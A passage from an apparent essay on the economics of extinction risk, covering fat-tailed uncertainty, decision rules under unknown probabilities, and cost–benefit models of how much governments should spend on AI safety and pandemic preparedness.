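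Suppose that growth follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean *m* and a known standard deviation *s*. The expected value is then

$$e^{-\gamma m+\frac{1}{2}\gamma^2 s^2}$$

With a γ of 2, an *m* of 1 and an *s* of 0.5, people would give up only 0.22 units today for a sure unit later, because they expect to be much richer by then. But that amount rises very quickly as the future becomes more uncertain. It is 1 if *s* is 1, about 400 if *s* is 2, and about 9 million if *s* is 3.

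In practice nobody knows *s*. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, and a limited record can never rule out a large value. Weitzman assumes *n* observations and a starting belief that gives large values of *s* less weight, with a strength of *k*. After people have learned from the data, the weight on a large *s* shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$s^{-(n+k)}$$

If *n* + *k* is 20, doubling *s* from 3 to 6 divides its weight by about a million but multiplies the value of a sure unit by more than 10²³. For any finite number of observations, the value grows faster than the weight shrinks once *s* is large enough, so the average value over all possible values of *s* is infinite.

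Averaging over the unknown *s* also changes the forecast of growth. The forecast distribution looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, because a very bad outcome could come from a world more volatile than estimated from the data.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) uses a simpler model to show why the tail matters. In this model, if the planet warms by *T* degrees, consumption falls to 1/(1 + *T*) of its present level. Pindyck compares two distributions for *T* that give nearly the same chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. The value of an extra unit of consumption in the table assumes a γ of 2.

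| Warming | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Chance of at least this much, thin tail | Chance of at least this much, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 18% | 30 | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 9% | 121 | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 15°C | 6% | 256 | 0.055% | 2.5% |
| 20°C | 5% | 441 | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The value of an extra unit multiplied by the chance of needing it is about 3 in the top row for both distributions. By the bottom row the product falls to 0.02 with the thin tail, but with the fat tail it rises to 7.6 and keeps rising at higher temperatures. The expected value of an extra unit is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one.

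### Why a finite value for extinction removes the infinity

The infinity depends on people being alive with almost nothing to consume. Weitzman knew that this was unrealistic and set a minimum level of consumption, *D*, below which people die. To find *D*, he used a version of the value of a statistical life (VSL). If λ (lambda) is that value as a multiple of a year's consumption, then

$$D=\left[1+(\gamma-1)\lambda\right]^{-1/(\gamma-1)}$$

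With a γ of 2 and a λ of 100, roughly the values that studies of individual risk suggest, *D* is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. An extra unit is then worth at most about 10,000, so its expected value is finite. The dismal theorem, in its exact form, is that this expected value grows without limit as λ increases.

Weitzman thought the right λ for the end of civilisation might be far above 100, but did not claim to know it. The formula implies that people would give up about 33 per cent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 per cent chance of a life-ending catastrophe if λ is 100, and about 83 per cent if it is 1,000.

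The infinite version of the theorem fits extinction badly. Without a minimum level of consumption, the formula implies that a society whose members survive on almost nothing is infinitely worse off than one at today's level. Extinction leaves no such survivors, and if the loss from a death is finite, nobody can lose more than that. An analyst who puts a finite value on everything extinction would destroy therefore gets a finite expected loss, equal to the probability of extinction multiplied by that value.

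Uncertainty about the probability still matters, because the expected loss depends on the average of the plausible probabilities, and the highest ones can dominate that average. But the average can't exceed 100 per cent, however little anyone knows.

### What the critics accept and reject

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, objected that the infinite expected value depends on very strong assumptions. His paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) describes a tail in which the probability density of consumption *c* near zero is proportional to *cᵏ*, where *k* is different from Weitzman's *k*. A smaller *k* means a fatter tail. A fat tail alone does not make the expected value of an extra unit of consumption infinite, because γ must also be at least 1 + *k*.

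To see how fat the tail might be, Nordhaus studied falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Assuming a *k* of 3, in line with the estimates, he concluded that γ would have to be at least 4 for the dismal theorem to hold, which he considered higher than people's behaviour normally implies. But for falls of more than 70 per cent, the estimate of *k* was only 2.36, which would lower the threshold for γ to about 3.4, well within the range of 2 to 5 that Martin and Pindyck cite. That estimate is very imprecise, and every country in the data had survivors, so the record is weak evidence about extinction in either direction.

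Nordhaus also pointed out that treating losses as unlimited would lead to absurd decisions. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero. Under the standard utility function, people should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

The theorem also leaves out policy. The very worst outcomes might make the expected loss infinite without affecting which policy is best, if no available policy could prevent them. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that there is no universal rule for when to use cost–benefit analysis.

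Pindyck objects that an extra unit of consumption can't be infinitely valuable to anyone. If its value stops rising at some level of poverty, the infinity disappears, and the thin tail can even give a larger answer than the fat one. The table shows the results of Pindyck's formulas with several such limits, including the two values of *D* from Weitzman's model.

| Consumption level at which the value stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
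|---|---|---|
| 14% of today's | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 9% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 1% (λ = 100) | 13 | 63 |
| 0.1% (λ = 1,000) | 13 | 298 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

The top row supports Pindyck, since the thin tail gives the larger value. But the lower rows support Weitzman (2011), who replied in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that "infinity is a side show". The main problem is that with a fat tail the result depends on a limit that nobody can measure. Lowering that limit from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of today's consumption barely changes the answer with the thin tail, but multiplies it by nearly five with the fat tail.

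Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, added that Nordhaus used the same utility function in his own climate models. If that function is unreliable in extreme cases, so are the results that depend on it. One response is to choose a better function, and Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues work out which ones make a cost–benefit analysis less dependent on assumptions about the tail. But a function that makes the results stable may not describe what people value.

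The critics are right that the theorem can't justify spending nearly everything on one danger, but so is Weitzman that a single answer from a model with an arbitrary limit is misleading. Superintelligence offers no past cases from which to estimate the tail, so an analyst studying it should at least show how the result changes with the assumed worst case.

### Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

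Some economists think no calculation of this kind is suitable when probabilities are unknown. Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz told The Intercept that "we cannot pretend" to know the probabilities of extreme climate events. Several decision rules rely less on probabilities, or don't use them at all.

A useful test is a choice in which every option carries some risk of extinction. Suppose a government can allow companies to build superintelligence now, make them wait through a long period of safety research, or ban it permanently. A ban leaves humanity exposed to pandemics and other dangers that AI might have helped to prevent. The table gives invented figures for the total risk of extinction over a century, depending on how hard it is to align AI with human aims.

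| Option | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1% | 20% |
| Build later | 1.5% | 6% |
| Never build | 4% | 4% |

If both cases are equally likely, the average risk is 10.5 per cent for building now, 3.75 per cent for building later and 4 per cent for never building. Someone who wanted only to minimise the risk would build later if the chance that alignment is hard was between about 3 and 56 per cent.

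**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but as a general rule it is far too cautious. Someone who followed it strictly would never cross a road to collect a prize, because a car might kill them. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends it only in limited circumstances, roughly when nobody can assign probabilities, one option could end far more disastrously than the others, and avoiding that option doesn't impose enormous costs or sacrifice enormous gains.

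The government's choice fails Sunstein's test. Extinction is the worst outcome of each of the three options, so maximin can't be used to rank them. Giving up superintelligence might also mean giving up enormous gains. Maximin works much better for mirror bacteria, because refusing to create them means giving up little and probably carries no comparable danger.

**Ambiguity aversion** is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a strict version, in which a person judges each option by its expected result under the least favourable probabilities that seem plausible.

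In the government's case, this means comparing the highest figure in each row, so the rule favours a permanent ban. This result depends on treating only AI risk as uncertain, because ambiguity aversion supports holding back only when the dangers of holding back are better understood than the dangers of building. If pandemics could also turn out much worse than expected, the highest figure might be 10 per cent for never building and 8 per cent for building later, and the same rule would favour building later.

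Weitzman suggested that economists might not need a separate rule of this kind. In his model, people who maximise expected utility already try very hard to avoid unknown risks, because not knowing *s* makes terrible outcomes more likely.

**Safety thresholds** set a maximum acceptable risk and let people choose among the options that meet it. Dutch engineers have long used them for flood defences, designing the most important ones to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. A permanent ban is the only option that stays within a 5 per cent limit both if alignment is easy and if it is hard. Raising the limit to 10 per cent would also allow building later, which the government could choose for the benefits AI would bring.

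A threshold is easy to explain and to enforce, but someone has to choose it. An appealing choice is about 0.1 per cent per century, which matches the upper limit of one in 87,000 a year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated, with modest confidence, for the risk of natural extinction. None of the three options meets it, and a government that relies on a threshold alone has no way to choose when every option fails. A threshold can also encourage complacency, because an option with a 4.9 per cent risk meets a 5 per cent limit even if a little more money would reduce the risk to 1 per cent.

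Except for maximin, these rules still need at least a range of probabilities. They are most useful as a check on a cost–benefit calculation. If building later is best on average but a ban is best under the least favourable assumptions, the government knows which uncertainty matters most. The Australian Treasury lecture also argues for keeping cost–benefit analysis. It accepts that extinction involves Knightian uncertainty, but argues that without cost–benefit analysis governments would lose a disciplined way to consider the size of the loss.

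### When tiny probabilities dominate

Even when every value is finite, a large enough loss can dominate a decision despite being almost impossible. Millett and Snyder-Beattie valued extinction at 10¹⁶ lost years of life. At that value, reducing the risk by one in a trillion is worth 10,000 years of life, the same as saving 200 people for certain when each has 50 years left. Nobody can measure a change of one in a trillion, so supporters of almost any project could claim that it achieves one.

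The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even if there is only a minute chance that he is honest.

The simplest solution is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. Weitzman objected that cutoffs are arbitrary and remove the outcomes that matter most when the tail is fat. A cutoff also lets small risks add up. Suppose a society ignores any risk of extinction below one in a million a year, and then approves 1,000 technologies that each carry a risk of one in two million a year. Together the technologies create a risk of about one in 2,000 a year, or nearly 5 per cent per century.

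Nordhaus uses earthquakes to illustrate a practical way to test a cutoff. A planner might work out how far buildings should stand from a fault by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year, then repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. If the recommended distance hardly changes, the planner can safely ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the recommendation depends on the choice of cutoff.

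Another proposal is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be, as Pindyck does for the value of extra consumption. The mugger then can't always persuade someone by promising more. But near the limit, making an outcome vastly better adds almost nothing to its value. Someone who values outcomes this way might refuse a future a million times better than the present one because it came with a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of losing what they already have.

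A third approach is to become more sceptical of a claim as its stakes rise. This is sensible in cases like Pascal's mugging, since anyone can invent a larger number. But it solves the problem only if the probability falls faster than the stakes grow, which amounts to assuming a thin tail. It may also lead us to dismiss a real danger because it is so large.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every solution has a serious drawback. Someone who is sure of receiving a benefit might be offered ten times as much in return for a 1 per cent reduction in the chance of receiving it. Accepting seems reasonable, but after 2,000 such trades the chance is only about two in a billion, though the possible benefit is unimaginably large. Anyone who objects to the final gamble must either refuse one of the trades, however much it offers, or accept that each option can be better than the one before it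 without the last being better than the first.

The case for reducing extinction risk can be made without multiplying the probability of an almost impossible event by an astronomical number of future lives. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent, which is higher than many risks that people routinely insure against. A programme that reduced it by a tenth would save, on average, eight million of the people now alive. Either the 1 per cent or the programme's assumed effect could be wrong.

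## How much a society should pay to lower the risk

A programme that saves eight million lives on average may still cost too much, so a government needs a price for each life saved. American agencies use a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. US output per head is about $85,000 a year, so the average American should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove that risk.

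Few people could pay that at once, but spread over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 per cent of output per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses this calculation to argue that the United States could justify spending about 5 per cent of its output every year on making AI safer. The calculation counts only Americans who are already alive. It also assumes that the money removes the whole risk, which no known programme would do. Jones built a model to work out the right amount to spend, which depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

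### Jones's model

The model describes a society of identical people who care only about themselves. For ten years they divide their income between consumption and measures against AI risk. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. People choose the spending *x* that gives the highest value of

$$u(y-x)+\left[1-p(x)\right]\beta V$$

Here *y* is income, *u* is the utility of what they have left to consume, and *p*(*x*) is the chance of extinction. *V* is the utility of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β (beta) discounts it because it comes later. They should keep spending until the utility they lose by consuming one dollar less equals the expected utility they gain from a better chance of survival.

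Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1 per cent, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. A full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. If people spend *n* years' worth of output in total, the risk is therefore

$$p=1\%\times\left(0.5+0.5\times0.5^{\,n}\right)$$

One year's output lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, and a second would lower it to 0.625 per cent.

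| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's output would eliminate | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of an American's remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

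Jones also sets γ at 2 and discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. With these values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of output each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
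| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's output eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One year's output eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |

Very effective spending gives a lower figure than the baseline because people need less of it.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations, which drew them at random from the ranges in the first table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent.

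In the model, spending nothing is best if the baseline risk falls to 0.1 per cent, or if money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk as in the baseline. Some forecasters put the risk that low. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists the 2022 tournament's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2050, which were 0.03 per cent for superforecasters and 1.1 per cent for experts. The best level of spending in the model is zero at the superforecasters' figure, while the experts' figure is close to Jones's baseline.

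### Comparing cost and benefit in the same units

These results are hard to reconcile with the value of $10 million per life that they assume. By Jones's own estimate, eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline would be worth 60 per cent of one year's output. But spending 15.8 per cent of output for ten years costs 158 per cent of a year's output and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk. People would pay about four times what the reduction is worth to them.

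The mismatch appears to come from the units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' output but the value of life in single years of consumption, which gives the benefits ten times too much weight. If both are measured in single years, the first dollar spent in the baseline brings only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. A rough recalculation suggests that zero would also be best in most of the simulations. Jones used the same values in slides from August 2025 and still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year is justified in most cases.

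Spending can still be worthwhile after the correction, but this depends more on how large the risk is and how much of it spending would remove. With the other baseline values unchanged, some spending is worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. If the risk is 5 per cent, the best amount is about 8 per cent of output a year. At a risk of 1 per cent, some spending is worthwhile if devoting one year's output to it would eliminate more than about 80 per cent of the removable risk, instead of half.

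The baseline's assumption about effectiveness is also rather pessimistic for small budgets. It implies that spending $310 billion, about 1 per cent of a year's US output, would lower the risk by less than 0.004 of a percentage point. Someone who thinks a few billion dollars of good research could make a real difference to AI safety will find this effect much too small.

### A $400 billion programme

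In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley instead ask whether a ten-year American programme of specific measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would pass the cost–benefit test that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people.

About $176 billion of the programme would go on pandemic preparedness, such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines. Another $122 billion would go on building and running a network to monitor waterways and sewage for new pathogens. Work on nuclear risk and on AI safety would get up to $10 billion each. The total comes to about $320 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.

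They assume that the programme lowers the chance of such a catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 of a percentage point. At least five in nine people would die in one, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 of a point. Among 330 million people, that saves an average of 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount at 7 per cent a year:

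$$\frac{\$1.27\text{ trillion}}{1.07^{10}}\approx\$646\text{ billion}$$

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider their assumptions cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

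The weak point is the assumption that the programme would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and saying that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. How plausible it is also depends on the size of the risk. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the three dangers, which imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. To break even, the programme would have to remove about a thirtieth of that risk, or a third if the true risk is a tenth as large. Ord's figure for AI also includes disempowerment, which a calculation based on deaths should leave out.

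However, most of the programme can also be justified by the benefit of preventing smaller pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad have about a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, cutting that chance by a fifth is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they could pass the test even if they did nothing to prevent extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's case for better health systems doesn't depend on preventing extinction either. The AI measures lack similar support because no AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19 has happened.

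### Can the price of a small risk be used for extinction?

The value of a statistical life becomes a worse guide as a risk grows. Economists often estimate it from risks of around one in 10,000, and a 1 per cent risk is 100 times larger.

The $100,000 price is about 180 per cent of yearly consumption per person, so a typical person could not pay it out of one year's income. Under Jones's utility function with a γ of 2, someone who had to pay within a year would give up about 64 per cent of their consumption to remove the risk. If they could spread the cost over 20 years, they would give up 8.3 per cent a year, close to the 9 per cent that simple multiplication gives. The objection is therefore serious for a sudden emergency but not for a long programme.

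In *Existential AI risk*, a comment published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger but questions how Jones calculates the amount. One objection is that Jones values extinction as the sum of many separate deaths. People might consider the end of humanity less bad than that sum, and some philosophers doubt that it would be bad at all. People might also consider it much worse, in which case the sum is too low.

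Chevalier looks for evidence in what governments spend on protection against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence between 2015 and 2024, including the cost of a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. Chevalier generously puts the total cost at $3 billion, and guesses that the work halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would destroy the United States. On these figures, the work saves an average of about 4,000 American lives over ten years, at roughly $750,000 each. This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones assigns to an average American's remaining life ten years from now.

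Americans may value their lives at more than the low figure of $750,000, just as someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 would probably have paid more. To infer a low value, Chevalier has to assume that the government could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to. That assumption may be wrong, because the last few large asteroids are harder to find than the first few. Chevalier also suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, only 9 per cent of Americans thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence.

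Even so, governments spend much less than ordinary valuations of life would justify. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes Matheny's conclusion that these valuations would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. The United States spent about $300 million on it in 2025.

### What Covid-19 shows

Jones also draws on the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of output, mostly by going out less and working less, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. Jones argues that if they would do that for Covid-19, they should be willing to give up at least as much to reduce the risk from AI.

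The comparison with Covid-19 supports less spending than the model does. The pandemic cut output by 4 per cent for a short time, not every year for a decade. At the same ratio of lost output to risk, a 1 per cent risk would justify spending 13 per cent of a single year's output, or 1.3 per cent a year for ten years. That is still over $400 billion a year, and adjusting for the older age of most Covid-19 victims would raise it.

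Chevalier objects that much of the benefit went to those who paid. People who stayed at home reduced their own risk most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents extinction also protects countries that contributed nothing. Americans' willingness to protect themselves is therefore weak evidence of what they would pay to protect the world. The objection doesn't change the calculation for Americans, though, because Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, counts only American lives among the benefits.

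Jones acknowledges that the 4 per cent also does not show that the response was the right size. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that Americans should be willing to give up 28 per cent of a year's output to avoid a death rate of 0.44 per cent. Covid-19 is better evidence that a rich country can bear a large cost to avoid deaths than of how large that cost should be.

### What does a dollar buy?

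The most important unknown is how much spending would lower the risk. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) very roughly estimated that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.01 per cent would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. If that means 0.01 of a percentage point, the reduction would be worth about $340 billion to Americans at $10 million a life, which is far more than the lower cost but only about a tenth of the higher one.

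Disagreement about how effective spending would be also explains much of the difference between the two main calculations. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, over 20 times as much. This is why their programme passes an ordinary cost–benefit test while Jones's baseline, with its units corrected, does not.

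The economist Joshua Gans is more pessimistic about AI. He claims in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that AI is too valuable for anyone to do so. If that is right, the cost of safety is mainly lost growth, and very little of it would appear in a government's budget. Shulman and Thornley think money can help by funding research on alignment, how models work internally and how to govern them. A government could support both a slowdown and this research, but only the research fits Jones's model.

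Each safety measure also reduces the benefit of the others. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance of ending in an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance lowers the total by half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the second chance, the same research lowers the total by only a quarter of a percentage point. Showing that the first few billion dollars are worth spending therefore doesn't show that it is worth spending 8 per cent of output.

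A simple calculation can test a proposed budget without most of the modelling. In the August slides, Jones said that spending $100 billion a year was easy to justify. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, or about $2,900 for each American. At $7.5 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 0.04 of a percentage point, for example from 1 to 0.96 per cent. People who disagree about the budget can then argue about whether $1 trillion would lower the risk by that much.

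### Why a price for humanity doesn't set a budget

Older calculations put a dollar value on the whole human race. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One* that Richard Posner reached $600 trillion by valuing each of 12 billion lives at $50,000. Posner doubled the number of people then alive, six billion, to allow for future lives.

The $50,000 is very low because Posner sharply cut the value of a life for risks below one in a million. This led to the absurd result that extinction would cost a fifth as much as an asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people. Because the strike was more likely, Posner valued each life lost in it at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the cut persuasive. People pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but that is no reason to value each life lost less. Parson calculates that conventional values would make the cost of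 extinction 40 to 100 times higher.

To compare AI disasters, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) priced extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of Posner's figure and the world's total wealth of $487 trillion. Wealth is a poor measure of this loss because it includes houses, land and shares but not the people who own them. A disease that killed everyone might leave most of the buildings standing. Wealth also gives no value to the life of someone who owns nothing.

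At the other extreme, RealClearScience reports a total of $150 quintillion from counting all present and future lives at $50,000 each.

| What the total counts | Cost of extinction |
|---|---|
| The world's wealth | $487 trillion |
| 12 billion lives at $50,000 each (Posner) | $600 trillion |
| Posner's total with conventional values (Parson) | $24 quadrillion to $60 quadrillion |
| All present and future lives at $50,000 each | $150 quintillion |

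The largest total is about 300,000 times the smallest, and a government can't work out how much to spend from any of them alone. Posner tried to judge spending by dividing the current amount by the total loss. Dividing the $4 million a year then spent on asteroids by $600 trillion gives a yearly probability of roughly one in 100 million. If the true probability is much higher, Posner argued, governments should spend more.

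Parson points out that the rule leaves out how much the spending reduces the risk. If nothing can lower a risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the loss. If a cheap measure eliminates the risk, the right amount is the price of that measure. Because the rule leaves this out, a loss of $150 quintillion can seem to justify spending $750 trillion a year on asteroids, more than nine times the world's output.

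### What governments actually spend

Estimates of current spending on these risks are poor. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. They also estimate that the US spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and say that this spending has not grown much since and that much of it is poorly suited to the most extreme threats. DT Next puts spending at 0.03 per cent of what Jones said could be justified. If the justified amount is 1 per cent of US output, or about $310 billion a year, current spending would be roughly $93 million, which is consistent with Shulman and Thornley's figure for AI.

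Spending on AI safety may well have risen since these estimates, but even $1 billion a year, ten times Shulman and Thornley's upper figure, would be only about a third of 1 per cent of the $310 billion. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". *The Economics of p(doom)*, which describes a separate model by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also calls current spending close to zero and supports a very large increase. Chevalier reports that US budgets for 2026 kept funding for asteroid defence but cut spending on AI risk.

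The case for a modest increase in spending doesn't depend on Jones's larger figures. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost up to $10 billion over a decade. At $7.5 million a life, the benefit to Americans alone would cover that cost if the programme lowered the chance of extinction by one in 250,000, which is 1/2,500 of a 1 per cent risk.

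## How much future generations add to the calculation

The case for spending a few billion dollars more on AI safety holds even if only people alive today count. Many philosophers think this calculation leaves out most of the loss from extinction, because it ignores everyone who would otherwise be born later. Whether to count those future lives is an ethical question. How much they add depends largely on the discount rate and on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

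### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. He asked whether more is lost between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, or between that war and the one that kills everyone.

With today's population, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the survivors would add 80 million. Yet Parfit thought the last 80 million deaths would make a greater difference than the first 7.92 billion. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors' descendants could make up almost all of human history.

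Parfit expected most people to disagree. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this with a hypothetical catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people instead of Parfit's 99, to make recovery more plausible. The table shows what share of participants thought going from 80 to 100 per cent was the greater loss. It leaves out people who didn't rank the outcomes in the expected order.

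| What participants read | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity otherwise has a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the distant future unless someone mentions it. Participants may also have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers expected, and those who read the version with the better future learned from it that the population would recover. In a separate group of 28 people who considered existential risk the most important cause, 86 per cent agreed with Parfit without prompting.

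Concern for future generations doesn't make preventing extinction most people's top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants named the duty to protect future generations among the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad. But Americans ranked preventing it sixth out of eight public issues, just below law and order. In another American sample, the median answer was that the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30 per cent for preventing it to be the top priority. A short course in expected value hardly changed people's priorities.

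### Do people who are never born count?

The **total view** adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. On this view, if humanity dies out, all the good lives that would have followed are lost, so Parfit is right as long as the survivors would have recovered and future lives would have been good on the whole.

The main difficulty with the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people have excellent lives, worth 100 units of welfare each, for a total of 1 trillion. A world of 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, has a total of 2 trillion. The total view ranks the second world higher, which most people find very hard to accept.

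**Person-affecting views** count only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On these views, the absence of people who are never born is not a loss, because they don't miss anything. Extinction would still be terrible. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post written when the world's population was 7.6 billion, points out that it would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths. But on these views, killing 99 per cent of people would be almost as bad as killing everyone.

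Person-affecting views face the non-identity problem. Suppose a government buries radioactive waste in cheap containers that leak after 300 years. The decision slightly changes where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. By the time of the leak, its victims are people who would never have existed if the government had bought better containers. If their lives are still worth living, the decision has not made them worse off, so under a strict person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with it.

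Another problem with such views is that if creating a happy person does no good, creating a miserable one should do no harm, which few people believe. Someone who counts future misery but not future happiness has to accept that extinction would have a huge benefit, because it would prevent all future suffering.

The public seems undecided about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even if an undecided analyst gave the total view only 1 per cent of the weight, it would largely determine the answer. One per cent of 10¹⁶ future lives is 10¹⁴, over 10,000 times the number of people alive today.

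Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on the total view could demand extreme sacrifices from people today for a tiny reduction in risk, and that voters would not accept this. They suggest that governments fund projects for the far future, such as refuges that would help civilisation recover, only as much as present citizens are willing to pay.

### Discounting money and discounting lives

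Even on the total view, an ordinary discount rate gives the distant future almost no weight. At 5 per cent a year, 8 billion people alive in 500 years count for about a fifth of one person today. At 1 per cent they count for 55 million people, and at 0.1 per cent for nearly 5 billion.

Many economists, like Stern, think that high rates are suitable for money but not for lives. The standard formula for discounting consumption is

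$$r=\rho+\gamma g$$

where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and γ and ρ are again the curvature of utility and the discount rate on utility. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and γ is 1.5, *r* is 3 per cent even when ρ is zero. Later generations may get less from an extra dollar because they are richer, but that is no reason to think that their pain will hurt less or that their deaths will matter less.

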